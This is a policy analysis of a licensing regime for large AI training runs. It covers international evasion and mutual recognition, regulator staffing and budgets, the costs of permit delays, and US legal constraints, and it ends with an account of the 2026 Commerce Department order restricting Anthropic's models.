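Critics of unilateral rules argue that customers will rent compute elsewhere, and there is some evidence of this in South-east Asia. Once Chinese companies could no longer buy the best American chips, part of their demand moved to data centres in nearby countries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a path of least resistance around the controls. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026). Investors had other reasons for much of that spending, such as cheap land and electricity, but the projects that rely on Chinese customers are now at risk.

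Malaysia's response to the new rule, however, is evidence that US rules can influence data centres abroad. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the government told data centres to comply before the rule took effect. Within a week, it had also advised operators not to host or serve seven companies on an American blacklist (CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026)). Singapore was more guarded and said it was studying the details (Garekar's *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026)). Both governments had reason to be careful, because their data centres depend on American chips and the Bureau had threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips.

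The same pressure would probably work for a permit rule, at least for a time. A developer that was refused a permit in Texas would need a provider with 50,000 spare advanced chips in a country willing to displease the US government. An American developer would still be breaking American law. A foreign developer could move more easily, and may only need to order from a company in its own country. The United States would then lose the $432 million order and any chance to learn about the training run.

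China has the strongest alternative supply of compute. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest data centers, Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

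That gap matters a great deal in a race to train the largest model, but a Chinese developer doesn't have to match Colossus 2 to cross the fixed threshold at which a model would need a permit in the United States. If Colossus 2 had the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, for instance, Horinger would have 35,000, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about 84 days.

American leverage will also shrink as other countries make better chips, and threats may encourage them to try sooner. Selling chips abroad can reduce it too. The Institute for Security and Technology says the American policy of selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China increases the supply available for training frontier models there. The United States probably has enough influence now to get permit checks adopted in most places outside China where frontier developers train, but it may not in ten years.

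### Accepting another country's permit

Under *mutual recognition*, a provider would accept a permit from any participating government. If France and the United States agreed to this, the French developer could use a French permit to rent chips in Texas. The provider's software would check the permit's signature with the French public key and look up the serial number in the French register.

The governments would first have to agree on a compute threshold, which work counts toward it, and how quickly chips in one country must stop after another country revokes a permit. They would also have to connect their ledgers of large orders. Otherwise a developer could stay under the threshold by splitting a training run between countries, as easily as by splitting it between companies.

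The harder problem is that developers would apply wherever approval was easiest to get. Suppose five governments review applications, each makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, whether the training run is dangerous or safe, and their mistakes are independent. How often dangerous runs go ahead and safe runs are blocked then depends on how many approvals a developer needs.

| Approvals needed | Chance that a dangerous run goes ahead | Chance that a safe run is blocked |
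|---|---|---|
| One, from a single assigned government | 20% | 20% |
| One, from any of the five | 67% | 0.03% |
| Three of the five | 6% | 6% |
| All five | 0.03% | 67% |

If developers could choose which government to apply to, simple mutual recognition would thus be far worse at stopping dangerous runs than a single government. Participating countries could prevent this by recognising a permit only from the country where the developer's ultimate parent company is based, and by telling one another about every refusal. That would bring the risk back to 20%, provided no member was much laxer than the rest.

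### A standards body for permit issuers

An international body could look for members that enforce the permit rules laxly, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does for rules against money laundering. The FATF, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, publishes standards, sends experts from other countries to assess how well each member applies them, and lists countries with serious weaknesses. It cannot pass laws or impose fines, but banks elsewhere treat business with a listed country more cautiously. This costs the country money and gives its government a reason to reform.

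A similar body for compute could assess each permit issuer. If it listed an issuer as inadequate, providers in other countries would stop accepting that issuer's permits, and chip exporters might ask more questions. The assessors would need to read applications and refusals as well as the law, since an issuer with excellent rules may still approve every application. They could also test an issuer by submitting dishonest applications, as the US Government Accountability Office did with licences for radioactive material.

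Such assessments are slow. If each country were assessed every six years and the compute needed for a given capability fell 3-fold a year, it would fall more than 700-fold between assessments. The body would have to revise the threshold every year or so and use the assessments to judge how well the issuer worked. The body would also have little effect on a country that had its own chips and did not want to sell compute to foreigners.

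### Conditions on chip exports

The United States could also sell advanced chips only to data centres that promise to check permits. This would need few new instruments, because the Diffusion Rule's certificate already contained a promise not to rent chips for certain training runs without authorisation. A new version could cover every customer above the threshold, whatever its nationality. Foreign governments would surely object if American data centres did not have to check permits too.

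The value of a promise made at the time of sale depends on how much the exporter knows about what happens afterwards. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out chips in South-east Asia, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the government's account. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. Megaspeed was on the American blacklist by November 2026. The allegations remain unproven, but the investigation has already lasted many times as long as a 90-day training run.

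A data centre operator that broke its promise would lose future chip deliveries, but it could keep using the chips it already had until they were obsolete, unless the chips themselves enforced a licence requirement.

### Licences that several governments sign

A training run could instead require one permit signed by several governments. In a three-of-five version, five governments would each have a private key for signing permits, and the provider, or the chip itself, would accept a permit only if it had at least three valid signatures. A thief would have to steal three keys to forge a permit. But if three governments lost their keys or refused to sign, no new run could start anywhere in the system.

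The 6% in the table is optimistic, because the governments' mistakes would not be independent. They would all read the same application, and a developer that hid a bad test result from one would hide it from all of them. Requiring more signatures therefore protects better against a corrupt or careless government than against a developer that lies convincingly.

Governments would also gain power over one another's companies. If a training run needed both American and Chinese approval, each government could delay the other country's best developer and see that developer's plans. They might accept this if both feared an uncontrolled AI system more than falling behind. A narrower permit would be easier to agree on. For example, the governments could jointly approve only the compute ceiling, while each developer's own country would still review the run's safety.

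### What each arrangement would have to verify

Koopmanschap and Barten's 2026 comparison of international plans distinguishes between limits on compute, approval before training, and customer checks by providers. Foreign governments would need different evidence for each. A country can prove that it approved a run by showing the signed permit, and its providers can show their customer records. To verify a limit on compute, an outsider needs a trustworthy meter or an inspection, because compliance depends on what thousands of chips did.

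| Arrangement | What other governments must verify | How they could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | That the issuer reviews runs properly, and that orders in different countries don't add up to an undeclared run | Shared registers and ledgers, exchange of refusals |
| Standards body | That the issuer applies its own rules | Access to files, test applications |
| Export conditions | Where the chips are and who uses them | Sales records, site visits, checks on ultimate owners |
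| Multi-government licences | That runs stay within their ceilings and no unlicensed chips are training | Physical inspection now; tamper-resistant meters and off-switches later |

Close allies could begin by recognising each other's permits on the basis of documents alone, since they would mostly trust one another's inspectors and many of the data centres belong to the same few American companies. An agreement between the United States and China could not rely on documents alone, because either government might hide a training run by one of its own developers. Each would want to inspect the other's large data centres. But inspectors can visit only the sites they know about, so both countries would also have to account for the chips they had made or bought.

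## How much work would permits make for the regulator, and what would delay cost?

Officials have to read permit applications, handle requests for changes, monitor the runs and defend their refusals, whether one government issues run permits or several do. The number of officials needed depends mainly on which runs need a permit and how closely the issuer examines each one.

### How many models cross the threshold

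By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train, and 22 more that might have. The 33 models came from twelve companies, and 26 of the models were American. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26 operations, and Epoch AI labels its estimate for Claude speculative.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, give a median forecast of 77 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028. For 10^26, the figures are 24 and 81. About 44 new models a year would therefore cross the lower threshold in 2027 and 2028, and 28 or 29 a year would cross the higher one. The forecast range is wide, from 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

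Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a similar figure for the near future, about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, but projects 235 by 2030, or nearly 70 new ones a year. The 2030 projection is 61 if investment in AI levels off and 528 if it booms.

Both forecasts predate Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. McCandlish also said a threshold of 10^25 might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it would cover more Claude models. The forecasts for 10^26 may therefore be too high, and lowering the threshold to 10^25 may add more than the 15 or so cases a year implied by Kumar and Manning's medians.

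A threshold that moves with the industry would keep the caseload steady. If it covered only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far, Kumar and Manning expect it to catch 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. The regulator could plan its staffing around that, but the threshold would rise at the same time as better algorithms made a lower one necessary.

### Runs that produce no new model

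These forecasts count released models, but a permit covers a training run. Developers abandon some runs, restart others and carry out large experiments that they never publish. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of these use more than 10^25 operations.

The companies' total compute limits how many large runs they can do. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and used about half of its compute for research and training. At 40% efficiency, that half could perform about 10^28 operations in a year, enough for 1,000 runs of 10^25 operations or 100 runs of 10^26. The real number must be far lower, because some runs are much bigger and most experiments are much smaller. But if each large experiment needed its own permit, one developer could conceivably send the issuer more applications than Kumar and Manning's forecast implies for the whole world.

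The issuer can avoid much of this work by approving a whole project, with a ceiling on total operations, instead of a single training attempt. The example permit allowed 30% more operations than the developer planned. If the developer gave up 30% of the way through and started again, it would use exactly that margin. It would need a permit amendment for the extra time on the chips, but the issuer would not have to repeat the whole review.

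Updates to finished models are harder to deal with. DeepSeek made its R1 model by training DeepSeek-V3 further, so Epoch AI counts the two as one model. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now put much more compute into later stages. If the law counts all the compute used to train a model since its training began, even a small update to a model already above the threshold needs approval. The issuer could exempt updates that add less than, say, 10% to the model's total compute, though some of those would still make the model considerably more capable.

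### Two officials for every run

No government has a permit office of this kind, so the hours below are assumptions.

| Task | Hours per run | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | 2,000 | Eight people for about six weeks |
| Amendments | 200 | Two, at 100 hours each |
| Monitoring | 500 | Two hours a day for 120 days, plus a review of test results at a pause |
| Closing report | 100 | Comparison of the provider's and the developer's totals |
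| Appeals | 200 | One run in ten, at 2,000 hours each |
| Total | 3,000 | |

An official might spend 1,500 hours a year on cases after leave, training and meetings, so each run would occupy two officials for a year. The next table applies this to Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for 2027 and 2028. Each row includes the runs in the row above it and adds more.

| Runs that need a permit | Applications a year at 10^26 | Staff | Applications a year at 10^25 | Staff |
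|---|---|---|---|---|
| New released models | 29 | 57 | 44 | 88 |
| Plus one failed or unreleased run for every two releases | 43 | 86 | 66 | 132 |
| Plus three major updates to each released model | 128 | 257 | 198 | 396 |

Lowering the threshold tenfold increases the number of cases by about half in every row. Including failed runs and updates more than quadruples the caseload at either threshold. The legal definition of a run therefore deserves at least as much attention as the threshold, until the threshold falls well below 10^25 operations. These totals are worldwide. If American companies keep the share they had on Epoch AI's list, an American issuer would get roughly four fifths of the applications, plus those from foreign developers who rent chips in the United States.

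### What existing budgets would pay for

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal centre that tests advanced models, is the closest thing the United States has to a technical staff for this work. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at about $15 million a year, part of which is a loan. It estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a minimal version of the tasks the Trump administration has given it and $84 million for all of them. The president's 2027 budget requested $27 million for CAISI.

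The $84 million would pay for recruiting AI experts, developing tests and standards, running the tests, following foreign progress, and working with industry and other governments, but none of it is for permits. Only $13.7 million would go to monitoring AI progress and running evaluations. The think tank estimates that each technical employee costs $350,000 a year, including overheads, so that money would pay for about 39 people, enough to handle 20 runs a year if they did nothing else.

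The same method gives a rough annual cost for a permit office. The Institute for Progress adds about 30% to staff costs for contractors, computing and other expenses. An office with 57 staff would then cost $26 million, one with 88 staff $40 million, and one with 396 staff $180 million. CAISI's current budget would not cover even the smallest office.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger centre with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The setup cost includes a computing facility secure enough to hold a company's model weights, for which the proposal suggests 128 to 512 advanced chips might be enough. A permit issuer would need such a facility to repeat the tests an applicant ran on its last model, unless it used the company's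 own machines.

A proposed ballot initiative in California is closer to a permit system. It would create a commission to certify frontier AI companies each year, review notices of planned increases in their models' capabilities and, in limited circumstances, delay those increases. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expects this to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, generally covered by fees, assessments and penalties on the companies. By comparison, the state's Department of Justice expected to spend $2 million a year on eight staff to receive incident reports and enforce SB 53, according to the California Legislature.

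The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. CAISI would use the money to administer transparency rules and a system of private audits.

| Budget | Amount a year | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Justice, SB 53 | $2 million | Incident reports and enforcement |
| CAISI now | $15 million | Voluntary testing and standards |
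| Institute for Progress, minimal version | $26 million | Basic tests and standards |
| Institute for Progress, full version | $84 million | All of CAISI's assigned tasks |
| California ballot initiative | Tens of millions | Annual certificates and reviews of capability increases |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million | Transparency rules and oversight of auditors |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67 million to $155 million | Testing, emergency advice and research |

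Fees on developers could easily cover the issuer's costs. By the estimate above, each run costs the issuer about $900,000, or 0.2% of the $432 million bill for the 50,000-chip order. For a run of 10^25 operations, which costs about $21 million in chips, the same amount is 4%. A fee proportional to compute would spare smaller developers most of that expense.

Hiring qualified staff may be harder than funding their salaries. The regulator would compete with the companies applying for permits for people who can tell whether a forecast of a model's abilities is plausible. The Institute for Progress bases its estimate on a government salary of about $195,000 and says senior researchers would need higher pay.

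### Lessons from export licences

The United States already approves technology exports case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security licenses products with both civilian and military uses, and the departments of Defense, Energy and State help review the applications, as GAO describes. In fiscal year 2023 the bureau handled 37,943 applications in an average of 38 days and denied 2% of them, according to a wire report carried by Marine Link. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* puts the approval rate at 85%, so the bureau presumably returned most of the rest without a decision.

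The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* reports about 30,500 export license applications and an average processing time of 62 days for 2025. In *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), the US-China Business Council, an industry group, contrasts this with 38 days in 2023. A letter to the bureau published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) makes the same comparison. The comparison is fair but incomplete. The bureau's report also gives an average of 60 days for 2024, so most of the slowdown came before the present administration took office.

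Many exporters wait much longer than the average. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by a Washington research centre in early 2026, found that 56% of respondents had average waits above 180 days and a third had waits above 300. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, most of them large semiconductor firms whose cases are probably harder than most, and companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. But the official average leaves out applications the bureau hasn't decided yet, so it can stay low while the most difficult cases pile up.

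Some of the delay has little to do with the number of applications. Several companies told CSIS that the bureau seemed to be holding licences for China at the final stage until its leaders settled their policy. The median wait was 210 days for companies that mainly exported to China and 135 days for the others, though only seven companies were in the second group. A permit office with far fewer cases could have the same problem. If its leaders had not decided how much risk of a model aiding cyberattacks to accept, hiring more reviewers would only bring applications to the final stage sooner.

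The bureau also had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016, although export controls had expanded greatly, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025). Officials told GAO that unpredictable budgets discouraged them from planning beyond the next annual request. According to the senators' letter, the bureau has since lost roughly a fifth of its staff. A 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 also slowed reviews. Permit fees that the issuer could spend without a yearly vote in Congress would protect it from some of these problems.

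Export licensing differs from run permits in how closely the regulator can review each application. In fiscal year 2025 the bureau carried out 54 checks on foreign recipients before granting a licence and 1,786 after the goods had shipped. It receives about 30,500 applications a year, so it has to decide nearly all of them on paper. An office with 44 applications could visit every applicant, and would have to do so to catch the dishonest ones.

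### What 50,000 idle chips cost

If the issuer is slow, the developer in the running example may have to pay for chips it cannot use. The table shows the cost of leaving 50,000 H100s idle for three lengths of time: a month, the average wait for an export licence in 2025, and 180 days, since most of CSIS's respondents waited longer than that.

| Price per chip-hour | 30 days | 62 days | 180 days |
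|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $72 million | $149 million | $432 million |
| $3 | $108 million | $223 million | $648 million |
| $4 | $144 million | $298 million | $864 million |

The $3 hourly price used so far fits Anthropic's recent spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That would rent about 1.5 million H100s for the quarter at $3 an hour each, which is plausible because Anthropic probably had the equivalent of at least 1 million at the end of 2025. The estimate works out to about $109 million a day, so leaving 50,000 chips idle for a month would cost Anthropic roughly one day's spending.

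A large developer would seldom leave its chips idle while waiting for a permit. Fifty thousand H100s are about 3% of the fleet OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and the company could use them in the meantime to serve customers or run smaller experiments. Its loss would be the difference in value between the training run and that other work.

A developer can also apply before it starts paying for chips, since it settles the architecture one to three months earlier. A 62-day review would finish in time if the developer applied three months ahead. If it applied only one month ahead, it would have to postpone its order or pay for chips before it had permission to use them. The contract could instead set the rental to start when the permit is granted, but the provider would then bear the risk of delay and probably charge for it. If the provider could rent the chips to other customers in the meantime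 at 70% of the usual price, a 30-day delay would cost $32 million instead of $108 million.

The chips are most likely to stand idle when a start-up with one project and a fixed contract has no other work for them, or when the issuer pauses a run halfway through to look at test results. Such a pause would last a few days, but nobody could plan other work for the chips without knowing exactly how many. Five idle days would cost $18 million.

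Including contractors and computing, a reviewer costs about $454,000 a year, as much as 50,000 idle chips cost in three hours. A government that saved money by understaffing the permit office would impose far larger costs on developers and their customers.

Estimates of what AI laws cost companies can miss the cost of delay, because they often multiply hours of paperwork by wages. For example, a California estimate for privacy assessments, discussed in AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, values a lawyer's time at $100.61 an hour. If a permit application took 5,000 hours at that rate, it would cost the developer about half a million dollars, which is less than the cost of leaving its chips idle for four hours.

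### The cost of a later model

Even if every chip stays busy, a delay means the model arrives later. Suppose a developer expects a model to earn $5 billion, spread evenly over the year before a rival releases something better. If a 62-day delay does not affect the rival, the developer loses about $850 million in sales, nearly four times the cost of the idle chips. If the rival has to wait just as long for its own permit, most of those sales are postponed rather than lost.

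Export licensing offers some evidence of how delays could harm developers. More than half of the companies in CSIS's survey said they had lost business because of delays, and 88% said foreign competitors made comparable products. A permit rule that covers only one country's developers would also put them at risk of losing business to foreign competitors, although few foreign companies can yet match the leading American models.

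Customers also lose when a useful model is late, and unlike the developer, they have no lawyer pressing the issuer for a quick decision. But a delay gives the developer and the government more time to secure systems and test safeguards. That time has little value when the training run is harmless, so whether permits are worthwhile depends a good deal on how quickly the issuer can recognise harmless runs.

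### Four ways to reduce the load

Much of what the issuer needs to know, such as how the developer protects its models and handles test results, changes little from one run to the next. The issuer could examine these matters once every two years for a *developer licence* and require only a notice for each run. If 12 developers each need a 4,000-hour licence review, reading a notice takes 100 hours, and the issuer calls in one run in four for full review, it would need about 62 staff for 44 runs a year instead of 88. Developers would also get faster answers for routine runs. However, the issuer may not be able to tell from a notice why a run is more dangerous than the last one, so any large increase in compute or change of method should trigger a full review.

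A *fast track* would sort applications by risk. The Bureau of Industry and Security has one for exporters who urgently need a licence to protect national security, life or property, and they can request priority by emailing a justification, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Processing Focusing on National Security, Safety* (2026). This moves some applicants ahead of others without reducing the work. For run permits, it would be better to define low-risk runs in advance, such as those that repeat an approved design with no more compute. If half of the 44 applications qualified and took 100 hours each, the office would need about 60 staff. It should still fully review a few of these applications, chosen at random, because developers would have an incentive to describe their runs as routine.

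*Private auditors* could do more of the reviewing, as in the 2025 bill by the Center for AI Policy. The issuer would need only 44 staff if checking an audit took 500 hours, instead of the 2,000 for its own review. Audit firms can pay salaries that governments can't, and Illinois's audit requirement, which starts in 2028, should help create such firms. But an auditor that the developer chooses and pays may be reluctant to find serious faults. To reduce this risk, the issuer could assign the auditors and repeat part of some audits.

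A *default decision* takes effect when the issuer misses its deadline. It saves no work, but it determines who is harmed by a backlog. American export rules set a deadline with no default. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Procedures for processing license applications* requires the bureau to resolve every application within 90 days or refer it to the president. In CSIS's survey, only 22% of companies said their average wait was within that limit. Some time doesn't count toward the 90 days, such as while an applicant answers questions, which may explain some of the longer waits. In April 2026 two members of Congress introduced the *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026*, which would direct the bureau to decide within 90 days, report more to Congress and undergo an audit, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*.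 The bureau's own rules already contain a 90-day deadline, so the bill suggests that a deadline alone does little to prevent delay.

If applications were approved automatically when the issuer missed its deadline, the issuer would have a strong reason to be punctual, but a backlog would let dangerous runs through. With a 30-day deadline, every application pending at the start of a 43-day government shutdown, or filed in its first 13 days, would have been approved. Developers could also overwhelm a small office by applying all at once. If applications were refused automatically instead, no run would start unexamined, but the issuer could block a developer indefinitely by doing nothing.

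If the regulator misses its deadline, a fast-track application could be approved automatically, since a mistake matters less there, provided that the deadline is paused during a shutdown. A full-review application should be refused, and the regulator should return the fee and pass the case to a named senior official, who would have ten days to decide and give reasons. A provider would still need a token for an automatically approved run, because it could not otherwise tell that run from one still waiting. The issuer's software would therefore have to sign a token when the deadline passed.

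## Would a permit requirement be lawful, and what limits the power to refuse?

An American developer could sue the regulator over a refusal. It would probably argue that no statute gave the regulator the power to refuse, that training a model is a form of speech, and that officials decided the case unfairly. Today the developer would very likely win on the lack of a statute alone. If Congress passed a permit law, the outcome would depend on the law's wording and how officials applied it.

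### Powers over foreign and American customers

Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, looked for ways the US government could license AI hardware, the creation of models and their release without new legislation. Their short answer was that it could not, even though they deliberately included unlikely candidates, such as the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The table shows what the government could do about a training run under four of the more promising powers.

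| Existing power | Foreign customer | American developer training at home |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Can require a licence to send chips abroad, but renting chips in Texas probably isn't an export | No export to license |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Can restrict dealings in which a foreigner has an interest, during a declared emergency | Little or nothing |
| Defense Production Act | Can demand information from companies in the United States | Can demand information; power to make providers refuse customers is doubtful |
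| Conditions on federal contracts | Only if it sells to the government | Only if it sells to the government |

The Defense Production Act comes closest to supporting a permit check. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of ways to restrict dangerous AI, Mark and Scher (2025) think a generous reading of the Act might let the president make cloud companies serve government-vetted customers first or refuse unvetted ones. But Congress designed the Act to secure supplies for national defence, and Mark and Scher consider it too risky a basis for restricting AI. The Act also needs regular renewal, and the 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025 (Bullock et al.).

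Conditions on federal contracts would apply to any developer that wanted to sell to the government. But they would give the officials who buy AI a say in what developers may train.

Recent Supreme Court decisions make it harder for an agency to use an old statute for a new purpose. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had used its power to set the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants to push the industry away from coal. The Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of such economic and political importance (the *major questions doctrine*). In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies.

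An agency that relied on a statute about exports or military supplies to regulate American training runs would therefore probably lose in court. A permit law should state plainly that the regulator may refuse a training run and that providers must withhold compute from any run the regulator has not approved.

### Is training a model a form of speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts are especially suspicious of a *prior restraint*, which stops speech before it happens. Requiring developers to get a permit before training looks like a prior restraint. Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", as thezvi reports. The digital-rights group EFF argues more generally that code is speech and that people need access to the best AI to express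 themselves freely.

The free-speech argument against a permit requirement draws on a dispute from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program, challenged the rule, and a federal court agreed in 1996 that his source code was speech. An appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, the version a machine runs. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question remains open.

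Mark and Scher expect courts to treat training algorithms like Bernstein's source code, because engineers write them and discuss them with one another. They think a model's weights are more like object code, because weights are long lists of numbers that people don't use to explain ideas to one another. Courts would probably protect text that people produce with a model as those people's own speech.

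A permit requirement for compute is easier to defend than a ban on publication. A refused developer could not rent 50,000 chips for its training run, but it could still publish its training code, describe the planned model in a paper and criticize the refusal in the press. Mark and Scher treat hardware as entirely outside the First Amendment.

The government must normally show that a publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage before banning it outright. The government persuaded a judge of this in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It later dropped the case, after another newspaper had published a letter on the subject. Keeping information secret was already difficult then, but a provider can easily withhold chips.

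The distinction between compute and speech is imperfect, because a government can restrict speech by restricting the materials speech requires. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink, partly because it fell on a few large newspapers. A developer could argue that AI needs chips as newspapers need paper and ink, and that a compute threshold also singles out a few companies. The government's best answer would be that the threshold applies to every large model, including one that forecasts the weather, regardless of any opinions a model might express.

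Even if a court decided that training was speech, a permit system could survive. Mark and Scher explain that courts accept licensing of speech if the law sets clear standards, officials decide promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal.

The last condition conflicts with the usual plan for run permits, in which the developer must show that its run is acceptably safe. A statute could divide the burden. The developer would have to supply the evidence, and a regulator that refused a permit would have to convince a court that the evidence was inadequate.

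The legal test also depends on the conditions attached to a permit. A ceiling on operations or a security standard applies regardless of what the model says, so the government would need to show only that the condition served an important interest, such as highway safety or energy conservation, both of which courts have accepted. A requirement that the model refuse to explain how to make a pathogen regulates content, so it would have to pass a much stricter test called *strict scrutiny*, which requires a compelling interest and a rule that restricts little more speech than necessary.

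Mark and Scher think some AI rules could pass even that test. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups to resolve conflicts peacefully. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. By analogy, it would not have to wait for an AI disaster before regulating, though judges may accept this more readily for biological weapons than for the more abstract danger of losing control of AI. A permit condition about a model's political opinions would almost certainly fail the test.

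### Changing the rules and withdrawing permits

Courts can overturn an agency decision that is *arbitrary and capricious*, for example because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradicted its evidence. A permit office would therefore have to record which forecasts and test results it relied on, and treat similar applications alike.

Federal procedure also makes rules slow to change. According to Mark and Scher, the White House can take up to 90 days to review a major proposed rule, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a final White House review can take another 90 days. Together these steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer comments. A new application form may need separate approval. Mark and Scher say this takes up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268.

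Better algorithms could make a new threshold out of date before it took effect. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI permits from White House review and public comment. But public comment is a check on a careless or biased regulator. It would be safer to let the regulator lower the threshold quickly and keep the full procedure for the standards that decide who gets a permit.

The Constitution also forbids the government from taking away liberty or property without *due process*, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision maker. The protection depends on what the developer already has. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a university lecturer had no right to a hearing when his one-year contract ran out, because he could only hope for another. A developer applying for a new permit is in much the same position, though Mark and Scher warn that money already spent on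 preparations might strengthen its claim.

A developer already training under a permit has much more to lose. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver was likely to be at fault. Revoking the permit in the running example on 30 April, two months into the run, would normally require a prior hearing too. Courts allow exceptions for urgent dangers, as when a city seizes diseased food, and a theft from the developer's systems might qualify. The statute could therefore let the regulator suspend a permit at once in such cases if it held a hearing within, say, five days.

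A regulator in the EU would face similar requirements. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business. It also gives people the right to be heard before an EU institution makes a decision against them, to be given reasons for the decision, and to challenge it in court.

### How the US government restricted models in 2026

The best recent evidence on how officials might use such powers concerns the release of finished models. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the relevant section did not authorise mandatory licensing for developing or releasing new models. That wording left officials free to use other laws.

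On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone.

Officials worried about reports that people could get around Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. A White House official quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the order as a last resort after hours of "begging them" to cooperate. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. Outsiders could not judge who was right. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that the government had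 published neither the order nor its reasons, and calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

Bloomberg obtained the letter four days later. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in Harvard Law Review, found the letter's legal basis weak. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by customers from a few countries, including Russia and China, but it applied to nearly every foreigner and did not identify any such use. The essay also casts doubt on whether using a model counts as exporting it, since the user receives only an answer and never sees the weights or source code. Commerce could reply that a rival can train a copy of the model on enough of its answers, but according to the essay, this would stretch the existing rules.

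Legion LegalTech, a California company whose Canadian developers had lost access, sued the United States on 23 June (Stanciuc 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Commerce allowed a limited group of vetted users to have Mythos 5 on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring general access the next day.

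Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request and after telling officials who the partners were. The administration cleared a wider release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner still listed which models the framework covered as an open question.

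Most of the legal argument over the June order does not apply to training permits. Commerce relied on the presence of foreign users, and an American company training a model in the United States has none. Officials could test Fable before acting, but a permit office would have to judge a model that did not exist yet. The order also took a working product away from paying customers, one of whom sued, while a refused training run would have no customers yet, so the public might never hear of it.

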